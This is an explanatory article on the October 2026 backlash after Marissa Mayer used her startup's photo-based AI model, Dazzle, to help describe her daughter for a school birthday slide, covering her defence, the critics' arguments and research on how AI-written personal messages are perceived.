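# Marissa Mayer's use of AI to describe her daughter, and the backlash of October 2026

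## What Mayer did, and what the app is

In October 2026 Marissa Mayer, the chief executive of Yahoo from 2012 to 2017, drew wide criticism after the *New York Times* reported that she had asked an AI assistant what made her daughter special. The assistant was Dazzle, the product of a startup Mayer founded in 2025. Dazzle answers questions and carries out tasks using the user's own data, mainly the photos and screenshots in their phone's camera roll.

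The girl's school wanted a one-page birthday slide celebrating her, and Mayer gave the request to an early version of the app. Many readers thought a parent should answer such a request without help. Mayer replied that she had been testing a prototype and that it had found details she had forgotten. Much of the argument relied on second-hand versions of the story, some of which were misleading about whom the school had asked and when it happened.

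### The birthday slide

Ahead of December 10, 2025, the fourth-grade teachers of Mayer's identical twin daughters emailed to ask for a slide celebrating each girl on their birthday. Mayer described the request in a post on X, which Constantin (2026) quotes at length in *Marissa Mayer defends using her Dazzle AI to describe her daughter*. In the version she gave the *Times*, a teacher wanted three bullet points on what made one of the girls special. The *Times* article called this "what felt like an impossible task", a phrase quoted by Loving (2026) in *Ex-Yahoo CEO Defends Using AI to Describe Her Daughter Amid Backlash*. It also said that the "range and complexity of potential answers" overwhelmed her, as quoted by Desai (2026) in *Former CEO faces backlash for admitting to using AI*, which suggests she had more to say about her daughter than three bullet points could hold.

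Mayer pasted the email into Dazzle, which described the girl as "empathetic, creative and an animal lover". That description would fit many ten-year-olds, which did not help Mayer's case once the story was out. Mayer said the app had produced more than this, and that she had added her own observations to the slide.

Alexandra Alter's *Times* article appeared on Sunday, October 25, 2026, and opened with the anecdote. Loving reports that it went viral the same day, and commenters on social media called it "bleak". Mayer defended the experiment on X on Monday, October 26. She spoke to *Fortune* on Tuesday morning, and Hinchliffe (2026) published the interview that afternoon in *Marissa Mayer's AI backlash reveals a bigger question*. Desai, writing for CTV News, wrongly dates the post to Wednesday and the *Fortune* piece to Thursday. Constantin was already quoting the post on Monday evening,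 and Hinchliffe's article is dated Tuesday, October 27.

The teachers had asked the girl's parents for the slide and had set the girl no work, but some press coverage made it sound like her homework. The summary at the head of IBTimes UK's *'This Is So Bleak'* (2026) says Mayer used AI to describe her daughter "for a school assignment", and Loving writes that she offloaded "an assignment for her daughter's birthday". Because the task was the parents', Mayer can't be accused of helping a child to cheat. That doesn't weaken the criticism that she used AI to describe her daughter, and may strengthen it, because a page that parents write about their own child has little purpose except to show what they think of her.

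The reports also obscured the date. The birthday was more than ten months before the article, but the reports came out about four weeks after Dazzle's public launch and read like accounts of a customer using a finished product. The year can be inferred as 2025. The company dates from that year, Mayer says her team had only just got an early prototype running, and only one December 10 fell between the company's founding and the *Times* article. The girl's age is consistent with this, since a child with a December birthday who was ten in October 2026 had turned ten in December 2025. Dazzle had no product on the market at the time and announced its funding thirteen days after the birthday.

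The anecdote is therefore poor evidence of how well the present app works. It is better evidence of what Mayer hopes the app can do, since she told it to a reporter ten months later, when she had a launch to promote. She has since said that the slide was never among the uses her company suggests to customers.

### Mayer before Dazzle

Mayer studied symbolic systems at Stanford, a degree that combines cognitive psychology, philosophy, linguistics and computer science, and she specialised in AI in both that degree and her master's, as she recalls in Semafor's *Ex-Yahoo CEO Marissa Mayer on her new photo app* (2024). She joined Google as an early engineer and became one of its best-known executives. In 2012 she became Yahoo's chief executive and the youngest woman then running a Fortune 500 company, according to Gerut's *Marissa Mayer* (2026). She left in 2017, after Yahoo sold its core business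 to the telephone company Verizon for $4.8 billion.

Mayer's conduct as a mother became a public subject while she ran Yahoo. She took two weeks of maternity leave, and Hinchliffe traces a long run of commentary about Mayer, motherhood and ambition to that decision. Mayer thinks people missed the context. She said at a *Fortune* conference in October 2026 that Yahoo could not have its chief executive away for three or six months. Gerut reported the remark ten days before the *Times* article came out, so Mayer's leave was back in the news when the new argument began. A less famous founder who told the same story about the same slide might have attracted much less attention.

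Her next company, Sunshine, is more relevant to Dazzle. She founded it in 2018, and its first product removed duplicate contacts from a user's address book and filled in missing details. In 2024 it added Shine, a photo-sharing app that pooled everyone's pictures of a party or trip, removed near-duplicates and picked the best shots. Mayer explained the move from contacts to photos by saying that people spend time with, and photograph, those they are closest to. She said a program that analysed a camera roll could work out "who you spend time with, when, where and why", though only in broad brushstrokes.

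Neither product caught on. When Shine launched, users on X mocked its dated design, and Mayer's co-founder, Enrique Munoz Torres, left about a week later. Sunshine had raised $20 million from investors, according to eWeek's *Ex-Yahoo CEO’s AI Startup Dazzle Raises $8M*, but SiliconANGLE's *Dazzle, a new AI startup led by Marissa Mayer, raises $8M* (2025) found only about 1,000 downloads on the app's Google Play page, which doesn't count iPhone downloads. In September 2025, Mayer closed Sunshine and sold its assets to Dazzle. The staff also moved to Dazzle, and Sunshine's investors received 10% of the new company.

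### The assistant and its business

Dazzle AI announced its first funding on December 23, 2025, an $8 million seed round that valued the company at $35 million. That valuation includes the $8 million, so on ordinary terms the new investors bought just under 23% of the company. Kirsten Green of the venture firm Forerunner led the round. Kleiner Perkins, Greycroft and several smaller funds joined her, and SiliconANGLE lists Mayer among the investors.

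This is a small sum for an AI company, far too small to train a large language model from scratch. SiliconANGLE guessed that Dazzle would adapt an existing open-source model. Mayer had said much the same about Sunshine in 2024, arguing that a small startup should not build its own foundation models (the large general-purpose systems on which other products run) when it could choose among those of bigger companies and adjust them. The press release of December 2025 calls such models "a reliable infrastructure" and says the remaining opportunity is in applications. But if anyone can rent the same model, a small company needs something else to set it apart, and for Mayer that is the user's personal information.

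She had made that argument to Semafor well before Dazzle existed. She said that someone who asks ChatGPT what to buy a nephew for his birthday next month has to tell it who he is, where he lives and how old he is. She expected the next large advance to come when a strong model could draw on a person's relationships and preferences without the user having to explain them. A teacher's request for three points about a particular child is a harder version of the nephew question. A model can produce plenty of pleasant adjectives for a ten-year-old girl, but it needs data about this girl to choose the right ones.

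Mayer would have an assistant start with photos for such data, although it could also use email or a calendar, which already hold many of a family's arrangements. She told the *Fortune* audience that if she had to be someone's personal assistant for a week, booking travel, buying gifts and clothes and keeping track of the children's schedules, she would ask for their camera roll. Part of her reason, as with Shine, is that photos record whom a person actually spends time with. An inbox is a poorer guide to that because much of what arrives comes from shops, schools and strangers, while a photo is usually there because its owner thought something was worth keeping.

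The other part concerns errands. Mayer says her team at Sunshine found that about 60% of a typical camera roll was worth sharing, and that the other 40% is "all the stuff we need to get done". Her examples are an appointment card from the dentist's office and a picture of a child's cleats (studded sports shoes), which reminds a parent to buy the next size up. People use their phone cameras to take notes, and many of these notes never pass through email. Sunshine treated such pictures as clutter in Shine and wrote software to separate them from those that belonged in an album, but Dazzle treats them as a list of instructions.

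The 60/40 figure is more useful as an account of how Mayer came to the idea than as a measurement. Gerut reports it as the team's conclusion and gives no sample or method. The two categories also do not cover everything, since blurred shots and duplicates are neither worth sharing nor require any action. The split probably varies too, for example between a parent of three and a student. Nor does it quite fit the anecdote that made the app famous. The teachers' email was an errand, but the pictures that could answer it, of a child and the things she makes and loves, must have come mostly from the 60% that people take because they want to remember.

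The app first analyses the user's photos to build a profile, which according to Pageau (2026), in *Marissa Meyer launches Dazzle AI photo app*, covers style, interests, hobbies, travel and "people who matter". Users can decide how much of their camera roll it can access. It then makes suggestions and takes on tasks, handing them to what Mayer calls human and AI agents, meaning people as well as software that can carry out jobs with several steps. She describes the result as a to-do list "that gets itself done". The human agents are easy to overlook in coverage that mentions only outsourcing to a machine. They make Dazzle resemble a traditional concierge service, with software added to identify what needs doing before the customer asks.

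Dazzle formally announced its launch on September 29, 2026, with an iPhone app. As of mid-October the app was open only to invited users, so few of the people who argued about it at the end of the month can have tried it. Mayer said the company would eventually charge a subscription, a fee on transactions, or both, and would keep a free tier. A subscription pays for help in general, but a fee each time the assistant buys or books something would give Dazzle a reason to find things for users to buy. Mayer said of her earlier apps that she preferred customers to pay directly, because she did not want a third party involved with information this personal.

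The pitch to women seems to have come after the company was founded. The press release of December 2025 mentions making technology useful in everyday life, but does not mention mothers or photos. By the following October, Hinchliffe described Dazzle as aimed at busy mothers, and The Week's *Marissa Mayer* (2026) calls it "women-focused". One reason Mayer gave the *Times* for this focus was that women "tend to take more photos", which would give an assistant of this design more to work with. Her other examples, the dentist's card and the outgrown cleats, come from running a household with children.

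Mayer told the *Fortune* audience that most of Dazzle's early adopters were men, but that she hoped women would take to the product and to AI more broadly. Ten days later the *Times* article introduced many women to Dazzle at once, and Hinchliffe says its critics include the mothers the company wanted as customers.

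## Mayer's defence

Mayer answered her critics twice, in a post on X on October 26 and in an interview with *Fortune* the next morning. She did not accuse the *Times* of misquoting her. She opened the post by thanking the paper and said she wanted to add context to one anecdote. That context changes the story a good deal. The *Times* described a mother who could not settle on an answer and got one from an app, whereas Mayer says she was a founder testing new software on a question she was well placed to judge, and was surprised by how well it did.

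### The case she made

Mayer says most facial recognition cannot tell her twin daughters apart. When the teachers' email arrived, her team had just got an early prototype running, and she pasted the email into it "to test its limits", as Constantin quotes her. She expected the app to struggle. She told Hinchliffe she particularly wanted to see whether it could distinguish the girls in photos and answer about only one of them. She denied having made "a conscious decision to outsource" anything.

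This argument is stronger than it appeared in much of the coverage. People testing a system usually ask questions whose answers they can check, and Mayer could only tell whether Dazzle had described the right twin if she knew both girls well. On this account, asking the question doesn't suggest that she lacked an answer. Founders also try unfinished software on whatever they have to hand, which for a parent could easily include a school email.

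Mayer also objected to the idea that she couldn't manage the slide herself. She wrote that she used Dazzle because summing up a child in a few bullets felt "laughably limiting", and because she wanted to see what "deeper threads" it might find. With room for three points, it is easy to choose adjectives that would fit half the class and leave out the odder, more telling things because they take longer to explain. A parent can want help with this because she has too much to say.

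Mayer wrote that Dazzle found kindergarten projects she had forgotten, including a "snake denomizer" and a "sandcat playground", and connected them to who her daughter is now, some four years later. If so, the app did much better than the three traits in the *Times* suggest, since very few other children are likely to have made the same things. It also didn't have to invent anything about the girl, because it used pictures from the family's own camera roll.

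Mayer says she then combined the app's findings with a few points of her own and showed the slide to her husband. He was "floored" and asked how she had remembered those details, according to the part of the post that Desai quotes. She told him about the app, and they both marvelled at what it had found. She told Hinchliffe that she had not taken the backlash as a comment on her parenting, "because I was going to do a slide anyway". Few people would have minded if she had looked through an old album before making the same slide.

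Mayer's last argument concerns Dazzle's purpose. She told Hinchliffe that the company suggests certain uses to its customers and that this was not one of them. She said she did not want to come between parents and their children: "What I'm trying to do is give them time." She had already expressed this aim at the *Fortune* conference earlier in October. Gerut reported that she listed "freeing people up" to live as they want among the benefits of AI, and said she thought it could make things better for families and for children's futures.

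An account of the app's launch, written almost a month before the backlash, partly supports her on the suggested uses. *Колишня гендиректорка Yahoo Марісса Маєр представила ШІ-асистента Dazzle* (2026), from the Ukrainian technology site InternetUA, summarises a TechCrunch journalist's trial of the app and lists two main kinds of use. One is errands that begin with a recent photo, such as adding an event from a poster to a calendar or finding someone to repair a damaged garage door. The other is personal recommendations for trips, birthday presents and things to do. Describing a child to her teacher is neither of these. But the article also reports Mayer saying that Dazzle can work out what a user's children are interested in, which is a large part of what the teachers wanted to know, so the slide was close to a use she was advertising.

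### How the accounts compare

The *Times* and Mayer disagree less than they appear to about whether she felt overwhelmed. The *Times* reported that the range of possible answers overwhelmed her, and Mayer denied that making a slide had done so. Both statements can be true. Her complaint that a few bullets are "laughably limiting" even resembles the newspaper's explanation. The two accounts differ on why she opened the app. In the *Times* she was stuck and wanted an answer, while in her post she was dissatisfied with the format and curious about the software. The words "overwhelmed" and "impossible task" are the reporter's narration, not a quotation, so readers cannot tell how closely they follow what Mayer said in the interview.

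The three traits and the kindergarten projects are also compatible. Both projects that Mayer named involve animals and sound like things a child made up, so they could be the evidence behind "creative" and "animal lover". An answer that gave the traits as headings and the projects as examples would fit both accounts. It is still odd that the public heard only the traits at first, because the *Times* quotes Mayer directly on what the app "came back" with. The reporter may have cut a longer answer, or Mayer may have mentioned the projects only after critics found the traits thin.

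The projects matter to her first argument too. "Empathetic, creative and an animal lover" could describe either twin, so Mayer would have needed a more specific detail, such as a project that only one sister had made, to know whether Dazzle had picked the right girl. Her claim that the app passed the test therefore depends on details that became public only in her reply.

Mayer's accounts of her motive are less consistent. In the post, she said she used the app first because bullet points were inadequate and second because the prototype had arrived. By the next morning, in the remarks Hinchliffe quotes, she gave testing the app as her only reason. People often have more than one reason for what they do, and a short interview leaves things out. But someone who only wanted to test the software could have read its answer and written the slide without it. Mayer put Dazzle's findings on the slide,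 so she was both testing a product and getting help with the slide.

Mayer's wish to save parents time also does little to explain the slide. By her own account, she would have made one anyway and ran the prompt to see what would happen. The time-saving argument defends the company, and she put it more bluntly to the *Times*, saying she was excited by getting things done "in seconds" that used to take minutes or hours. Georgia Garvey quotes the remark in her Alpena News column, *Marissa Mayer’s AI is solving the wrong problems* (2026). Readers who saw it a few paragraphs after the birthday slide could reasonably have concluded that Mayer thought making the slide was worth speeding up.

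The *Times* article gave other examples from her family life. Garvey mentions that Dazzle helped Mayer plan a glow-in-the-dark pool party for her teenage son and found neon pool toys to buy. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Yahoo CEO Marissa Mayer Says She Used AI*, adds sleepovers. Most of this is planning, which is different from saying what is special about a child. But by the time of the interview Mayer was using the app for many things at home. Her description of the slide as a test fits December 2025, when the software was new, better than it fits how she was using and promoting Dazzle ten months later.

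Only Mayer's word supports her claims that she expected the app to fail, that it told the twins apart, that it found the projects, and that her husband was amazed. Neither Desai nor Hinchliffe reproduces the slide or the app's full answer. Mayer has a good reason to keep a page about her child private, but outsiders therefore cannot check how much of it was hers. The timing fits her story, since Dazzle had no product on the market that December. The later version did less well for the TechCrunch journalist. According to InternetUA, it failed to take into account that the journalist's daughter could already roller-skate. One mistake with another family's photos does not show that Mayer's account is wrong, but it is a reason not to generalise from her success.

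Mayer also has money at stake, as Dazzle's chief executive and one of its investors. eWeek took her investment as a sign of commitment, but it is also a reason to treat her account with care where she is the only witness. In her post, she told readers that the response from users had been "terrific" before she got to the slide. She then told a story that would make a good advertisement, in which the founder doubts her software, it exceeds her expectations, and her husband is astonished. The details that help her as a mother also help her sell the app. That doesn't make them false, and she could hardly have defended herself without them.

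### Support from others

Some of the more useful defences of Mayer came from people who disliked what she had done. Warner (2026), in *Should You Outsource Your Child’s Birthday Party to AI?*, wrote that people online had made unkind assumptions about her parenting and her relationship with her daughter that the text "doesn't necessarily support". Warner, who has written a book about writing in the age of AI, still thought it a bit odd to use AI for so small a task, but he accepted that some people would benefit from Dazzle. His main complaint was about business. Mayer had admitted to the *Times* that she had not thought through what an AI-planned family life would mean. Warner, a former market researcher, considered it close to malpractice not to have studied how differently potential customers might feel about such uses.

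The retellings show that he was right about the unkind assumptions. TMZ wrote in *Former Yahoo CEO Marissa Mayer Sparks Outrage After Asking AI For Answers* (2026) that Mayer "drew a complete blank" when the teacher asked about her daughter. The *Times* had reported nearly the opposite, that she had too many possible answers. TMZ also called the request homework, and quoted a user on X who thought Mayer must have spent almost no time with her child, and another who said that people who can't think of three good things about their child shouldn't be parents. Both criticisms assume that Mayer had nothing to say about her daughter, but neither the *Times* nor Mayer said that.

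Other critics made smaller concessions. Garvey, who found the story very sad, allowed that such requests from teachers can be tricky, and she did not object to Mayer designing AI for women or showing them how she uses it. Harpreet Kaur, a Microsoft employee whom Desai quotes, called the anecdote "appalling and heartbreaking" but did not think Mayer was a bad parent. Dylan Jones, another LinkedIn user, was sure that Mayer could say what was wonderful about her children without AI, and thought she wanted publicity for Dazzle. This defends her as a mother but accuses her of a stunt, and Desai reports no evidence for the accusation beyond the obvious fact that a founder with a new app wants attention.

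AJ Dellinger was warmer about the product in *Gizmodo*. According to The Week, Dellinger thought it nice to see Mayer build something for women, because most tech leaders have been men and have imposed their biases on everything from training data to the way AI models communicate. Mayer similarly told the *Fortune* audience that she hoped more women would build AI, since they ought to have a voice in how it develops. But her own reasoning about women also shows bias, as she half admitted. When she told the *Times* that women are "more visual", she introduced the thought as "my own bias", according to Wilkins. Dellinger's argument is about who makes AI and for whom, so one can accept it and still think that Mayer should have written the slide unaided. The few sentences in The Week are not enough to count Dellinger as a defender of what Mayer did.

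Parents who have done the same thing would support Mayer's case better, but neither Hinchliffe nor Desai quotes one. The nearest example in the coverage is Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who said in 2025 that he could not imagine raising a newborn without ChatGPT. He was not talking about Mayer, and his company sells ChatGPT. The TechCrunch writer Amanda Silberling, whom The Week also summarises, cited his remark as further evidence that Silicon Valley is out of touch.

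Mayer's broader aim has more support. Nathalie Mansueti Stratton co-founded Hearth, which sells families a smart whiteboard and calendar for more than $600 plus a subscription. She told Hinchliffe that mothers who buy it want AI to handle things like meal plans and school forms so they can save their mental energy for their children. Leslie Feinzaig, a startup investor, wants technology to do the "gruntwork" and give parents time to work, rest and be with their children. Both have a commercial interest in family technology, as Mayer does. Hinchliffe thinks Mayer has been trying to say the same thing, but points out that one parent's grunt work may be a meaningful part of parenthood to another. Stratton says her customers want AI to handle logistics "and nothing more". Dazzle could do plenty within that limit, but telling a teacher what makes a child special would fall outside it.

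## What the critics objected to

Some people were angry at Mayer because they believed she could think of nothing to say about her daughter. They were mistaken, but critics made four other complaints that do not depend on that mistake, and the coverage often treated them as one. Some critics thought a parent should write the slide herself because its purpose was to make her think about her child. Some took the story as evidence that the people who run AI companies do not understand ordinary customers. Others thought that mothers need more help from other people, and that an app is no substitute. The mildest critics were happy to let an AI assistant handle a family's logistics, but nothing more personal. A reader can accept any one of these complaints without the others, and in places they contradict each other.

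### Whether thinking about the child was the point

Georgia Garvey, in The Alpena News, explains best why the slide in particular seemed the wrong thing to delegate. She calls it "a task to relish". Talking about how wonderful her children are is one of her chief joys, she says, and she has to make herself stop. She assumes the teacher meant to show the slide to the class, or at least to the girl, which would make it a chance for a mother to tell her daughter what she loves about her.

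Garvey's argument has two premises: that the slide is valuable because a parent has thought about the child, and that a parent who asks an AI assistant thinks less. If both are true, it doesn't help Mayer that the app gave a good answer. Garvey asks what would have been so bad about a slide that went on too long, or left out one thing because another had stuck in the mother's mind. Such a slide would be a poorer summary of the girl but would show what her mother had noticed. Garvey thinks a parent who uses AI instead tells the child that "the appearance of knowing her was more important than actually knowing her".

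The *Times* made it easy to suppose that Mayer had simply copied the three traits onto the slide. Right after listing them, it reported that she thought the answer was perfect, a line that the columnist Drew Magary quotes in Defector's *Marissa Mayer Is A True Idiot* (2026). Mayer did not say until the next day that she had added observations of her own.

Warner makes a more general version of the argument, which he had been trying out in public talks for a couple of months. He contrasts "optimizers" with "experiencers", using a child's birthday party as his example. Optimizers, whose outlook he considers the default in Silicon Valley, see an AI-planned party as a way to escape dull work that anyone could do. Experiencers think planning the party is one of the ways a parent shows care for the child. Warner thinks a parent who buys the cake still contributes to it if she thought about what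 it should be, but contributes only money if she lets AI invent the design and pays a bakery to make it.

By that standard the slide is a mixed case. Mayer says she combined the app's findings with her own points, so she had a hand in it. But she had asked the app what made her daughter special, which is the part that corresponds to inventing the cake. Warner did not press the point and described the slide as a small and "relatively meaningless" task, which is nearly the opposite of Garvey's view.

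Warner's main evidence is a childhood memory, but it is a better argument for taking part in a child's party than for planning one unaided. Every year, a dozen or so children went to a forest preserve outside Northbrook, Illinois, for a friend's birthday, with hot dogs and s'mores. As it got dark, the friend's father told a ghost story that terrified the young Warner, who says he can't remember any other child's party from those years. He remembers the father telling the story, and would presumably remember the evening just as well if an app had written the shopping list or even suggested the woods.

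Mayer could dispute the second premise, that a parent who uses an assistant thinks less about the child. Parents who look through old photos of their children usually think about the children more, and she says the app led her back to projects she had forgotten. This reply works for the projects but not for the three traits, which give a parent little to think about. It also depends on the parent still thinking about the child after the answer arrives. Mayer says she did, but she also advertises Dazzle as a way to get things done in seconds.

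### Whether AI executives know what people want

Amanda Silberling objected more to the tech industry than to Mayer. Her TechCrunch article of October 28, *AI execs may be too out of touch to build for the general public*, treated Mayer as the latest of several rich executives to recommend computers for raising children. According to The Week, Silberling blamed a culture that prizes efficiency, which she thought suited engineers designing cars or chips. "But our relationships with other people are not a tech product," she wrote.

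María José Gutiérrez Chávez, whose *Fast Company* article The Week also summarises, thought Mayer should have seen the reaction coming. People were already uneasy about machines doing their thinking for them, and in 2024 Google had withdrawn an advertisement in which a father used AI to write a fan letter for his daughter.

The resemblance is awkward for Mayer. In both cases a technology company promoted AI with a story about a parent, a young girl and a few sentences that matter mainly because of who wrote them. The differences favour her a little. Google recommended its example by advertising it, whereas Mayer says the slide was never among Dazzle's suggested uses. The fan letter was also supposed to express the child's own admiration, so the AI was writing on her behalf, while Mayer's daughter had nothing to write. But the advertisement supports Gutiérrez Chávez's main point, that a company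 founder telling such a story in 2026 had been warned.

The other precedents are less similar. Silberling cited Sam Altman's remark about newborns and ChatGPT. Altman has also suggested that parents make personalised podcasts for their children to hear on the way to school, according to *Штучний інтелект мусить полегшити життя керівників технологічних компаній* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of a TechCrunch podcast. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, has said he expects people to become more comfortable meeting their social and romantic needs through AI.

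A new father who asks a chatbot about his baby mostly wants information, as earlier parents did when they asked a doctor or bought a manual. The school podcast is closer to Mayer's case, since it could take up time when parent and child might have talked. Zuckerberg was not discussing parents. These remarks suggest that AI executives are poor judges of how they sound. They don't show that the public rejects the products, and Silberling accepts that people find value in ChatGPT and Claude.

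On the podcast, Silberling's colleague Kirsten Korosec asked whether companies like Dazzle had a bad product or were only describing it badly. Silberling thought it was a bit of both. According to Сизов, she imagines executives comparing the irritations of their own lives and settling on flights and dinner reservations. Silberling does not book a flight every week, and doesn't find it very hard when she does. Mayer had suggested in the *Times* interview that her AI might coordinate plans with her husband's, and Silberling wondered why people would not simply talk to each other.

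This criticism fits many demonstrations of AI assistants, but it fits Mayer only partly. She has talked about booking travel, but also about dentist appointments and outgrown sports shoes, which many parents who seldom fly have to deal with. The school's request for a slide was a common one. Critics who call her out of touch have a stronger case against how she responded to that request than against the problems she chose.

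Warner was bothered most by Mayer's admission that she had not thought through an AI-planned family life. He expects a significant part of the public to recoil reflexively from such uses. He advised the people building these assistants to leave Silicon Valley for a while and find out whether others want to outsource as much as they do.

Warner may be reading too much into one remark. Mayer was talking about family life in general, and her answer doesn't show what research Dazzle has done on its customers. He doesn't estimate how many people would recoil, and a small company can do well without them. Still, Mayer hopes to sell an assistant to mothers, so she should have expected someone to ask how it would change family life.

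Some people in the industry had already reached a similar view. In September 2026 Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian told CNBC that technology companies had explained AI poorly (Constantin, *More banal than people think*, 2026). Later that month Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella said "we are way too self-obsessed" (Endicott, *Microsoft's CEO admits the AI industry is self-obsessed*, 2026). If Ohanian is right, Mayer mainly needs a better anecdote. Endicott's own complaint is harder to answer, because he says average PC users wonder why their operating system needs a chatbot at all.

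Anthony Ha, a journalist on the TechCrunch podcast, made a good point that Mayer could use in her defence. He recalled being very confident that Uber would never spread beyond young city people with money to spare. People at technology companies have often succeeded by assuming that everyone else would eventually live as they do. Ha doubts that this assumption is working for AI, partly because many people now resent the suggestion that they should optimise every experience and would rather bring up their own children. Mayer could also say that nobody has to copy her, since she told Hinchliffe that "pretty much everyone" uses Dazzle differently. But she chose to promote the app with examples from her own family, and readers judged it by those examples.

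### Whether mothers need an app or more help

Garvey also thinks that Dazzle solves the wrong problems. She argues that the jobs parents are now told to hand over either help make life worth living, like the slide, or do not need doing at all, like planning the pool party for Mayer's son. No parent needs to worry about an elaborate theme, she says, and a "birthday themed" party would do. An assistant that plans a themed party in seconds also makes it easier to keep believing that a party needs a theme. Garvey contrasts worrying about themes with the situation of families trying to get through the week while groceries become more expensive.

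In *Why AI Agents Won't Fix Motherhood*, part of a newsletter series called "UNmachining Motherhood", Jones (2026) likewise wrote that Mayer "misidentifies the problem". *The motherhood we lost to managing husbands* (Howell, 2026), an essay for the Australian women's site Mamamia, is the best source for a detailed account of what the problem might be instead. Howell understood why people were horrified by the *Times* story, but it made her think about what had once kept her from knowing her own sons. She concluded that she had been too busy managing their father.

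Howell is now divorced. Every night she and her sons watch a sitcom with the lights off, and between the jokes they tell her things she doubts she would have learned any other way. While she was married, bedtime was something to get through. She read or sang to the boys while the sound of her husband's videos came through the wall from the living room. She could ask him to turn it down and risk his resentment, or settle the children over the noise. She also had client work waiting, because cooking, laundry and childcare had taken up the day. Even as she sat beside her sons, she was thinking about everything else she had to do.

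Howell argues that parents get to know their children in unhurried time together, and that a mother who has to manage another adult loses both that time and the patience to enjoy it. If she is right, a mother's difficulty in describing her child may begin long before the teacher's email, and software that finds an old school project doesn't address the cause. Howell acknowledges that she doesn't know how Mayer and her husband divide the work. In Mayer's account she made the slide and he admired it, but that is too little to judge by.

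Mayer could reply that Howell has described much of the work Dazzle is meant to do. Howell says the mental load, the work of anticipating and remembering what a household needs, is more than having too much to do, because a mother's mind "never gets permission to stop preparing for the next thing". Dazzle is supposed to identify the next thing before its user does. If it did so reliably, she could stop some of that preparing. It could not have made Howell's husband turn down the volume, and a mother who finishes the family's planning in seconds may find it harder to persuade anyone to share it. But a parent who wants a fairer marriage can still be glad, in the meantime, of a reminder to buy shoes. The objection is strong against anyone who says AI will fix motherhood, but weaker against Mayer's more modest claim that it can save parents some time.

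### Whether to stop at logistics

The critics closest to Mayer's business were willing to accept most of it. Stratton, the co-founder of Hearth, and the investor Feinzaig told Hinchliffe they would accept AI for logistics but not beyond that. They assume that only the result matters in much of a family's work. This is surely true of some tasks, such as ordering shoes, since few children care who remembered to do it as long as the shoes fit.

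Stratton is reporting what her customers want, and people who have already bought an expensive family calendar are likely to want help with logistics. She and Feinzaig also benefit if parents see the slide as an exception and are comfortable with other family AI. They may still be right, and Hearth's sales are some evidence that parents will pay for this kind of help.

The boundary is less clear than it sounds. Stratton's examples of logistics include school forms, and the request for the slide reached Mayer in an email from the teachers, so a parent working through her inbox could easily treat it as one more form. A birthday party is even harder to classify, because ordering the cake is logistics, but Warner sees choosing the cake as part of caring for the child. Parents would often have to keep one part of a task and hand over the other, and they would not all divide it in the same place.

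Mayer could accept this limit more easily than the other criticisms. She says the slide was only a test, and most of what she advertises is errands. The exception is personal recommendations, such as birthday presents. Buying a present for a classmate can be an errand for a parent who has forgotten the party, but few would describe buying one for their own child that way.

Limiting AI to logistics would not satisfy the other critics. Stratton and Feinzaig want AI to take over the planning that wears mothers out. Howell's essay suggests that another adult should do some of it, Garvey would drop some of it, and Warner would keep some because he thinks planning is a way to show love. A mother who automates the meal plan has less to do, but she may still be the only person who checks it. Stratton's customers are also a problem for Silberling's argument, since they pay for help with arrangements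 that Silberling doesn't find especially hard. But she was thinking of flights and restaurants, which come up less often than school forms.

### What the online reaction can show about opinion

The reaction on X and elsewhere can't show how many people share any of these objections. Readers who found the anecdote unremarkable had little reason to post about it. Harsh or funny posts spread further than mild ones, and journalists then chose a few of those that had spread. TMZ reported outrage and quoted three people, one of whom only hoped that the story was an exaggeration. Hinchliffe found critics among technology sceptics, mothers and Dazzle's competitors, who had a business reason to join in. Many people were also reacting to a version in which Mayer's mind had gone blank, so their anger can't be counted as a judgement on what she says she did.

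Magary's column in Defector shows how unreliable such impressions are. He is among the most hostile writers on the subject, and calls AI a "provably malevolent technology". Yet he concedes that, judging by the people he knows, his opposition puts him in the minority. Friends and relatives use AI, and his child once watched a teacher put a pupil's question to ChatGPT. He also writes that polls show Americans to be broadly on his side. Both could be true, because people often use things they disapprove of. Neither angry posts nor heavy use is therefore a good measure of approval. Mayer's report of a "terrific" response from Dazzle's users calls for the same caution, because those users already wanted an AI assistant.

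The backlash is better evidence of why people objected than of how many did. Stratton and Feinzaig want families to use more AI, so the objections did not come only from people who dislike it. Several people with different views of the technology thought that telling a teacher about a child was unlike ordering pool toys. Their objection is useful for Mayer to know about, whether a tenth of parents share it or most do.

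Some of the disagreement is about values, but much of it depends on questions of fact. Garvey assumes that a message about a child means less if AI helped to write it, while Mayer's defence assumes that true and specific details can make up for the help. They also differ on whether an app that searches the camera roll helps a parent remember her child or does the remembering for her. Silberling says a computer can't understand human emotion, whereas Mayer believes Dazzle connected old school projects to who her daughter is now. Stratton and Feinzaig expect AI to give mothers back their time, but Howell's experience suggests this depends on who else in the house is willing to help. The daughter's own view of the slide, and of an app searching through pictures of her, also matters, but the adults have mostly guessed at it.

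## Does using AI make personal words worth less?

The critics' belief that AI makes a message about a child worth less combines three claims: that onlookers think less of the parent, that the recipient values the words less, and that the words or the relationship really are worse. There is good evidence for the first two, at least when adults are asked to imagine the situation, but much less for the third.

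Researchers study reputation by describing someone who did or did not use AI and asking strangers to rate that person's warmth, honesty or effort. They study what a message is worth to its recipient by showing everyone the same text, varying what they say about its author, and asking how sincere or supportive it feels. Because the text never changes, this second method can't show whether AI writes worse messages. To test that, researchers need to have readers compare texts without knowing who wrote them, and to follow real writers and recipients to see how they fare.

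### What people think of the sender

In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) asked 647 American adults to imagine an email from someone called Alex. Some imagined a thank-you from a close friend, and others imagined a nanny's application, a cover letter or feedback on a project. The researchers told one group that Alex had written every word, and another that Alex had generated the whole message with a chatbot and changed nothing. They told a third group that either was possible, and a fourth nothing about AI. Everyone then rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity, thoughtfulness and intelligence.

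Participants who knew about the chatbot rated Alex much lower than those who believed he had written the email. The difference was 1.69 standard deviations, about twice what psychologists usually call a large effect. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random participant who believed Alex wrote the email would rate him higher than a random participant who knew about the chatbot about 88% of the time. The wording can't explain this, because ChatGPT wrote all the emails, including those that participants thought were Alex's own. One participant was hurt that Alex "didn't even take the time to thank me himself".

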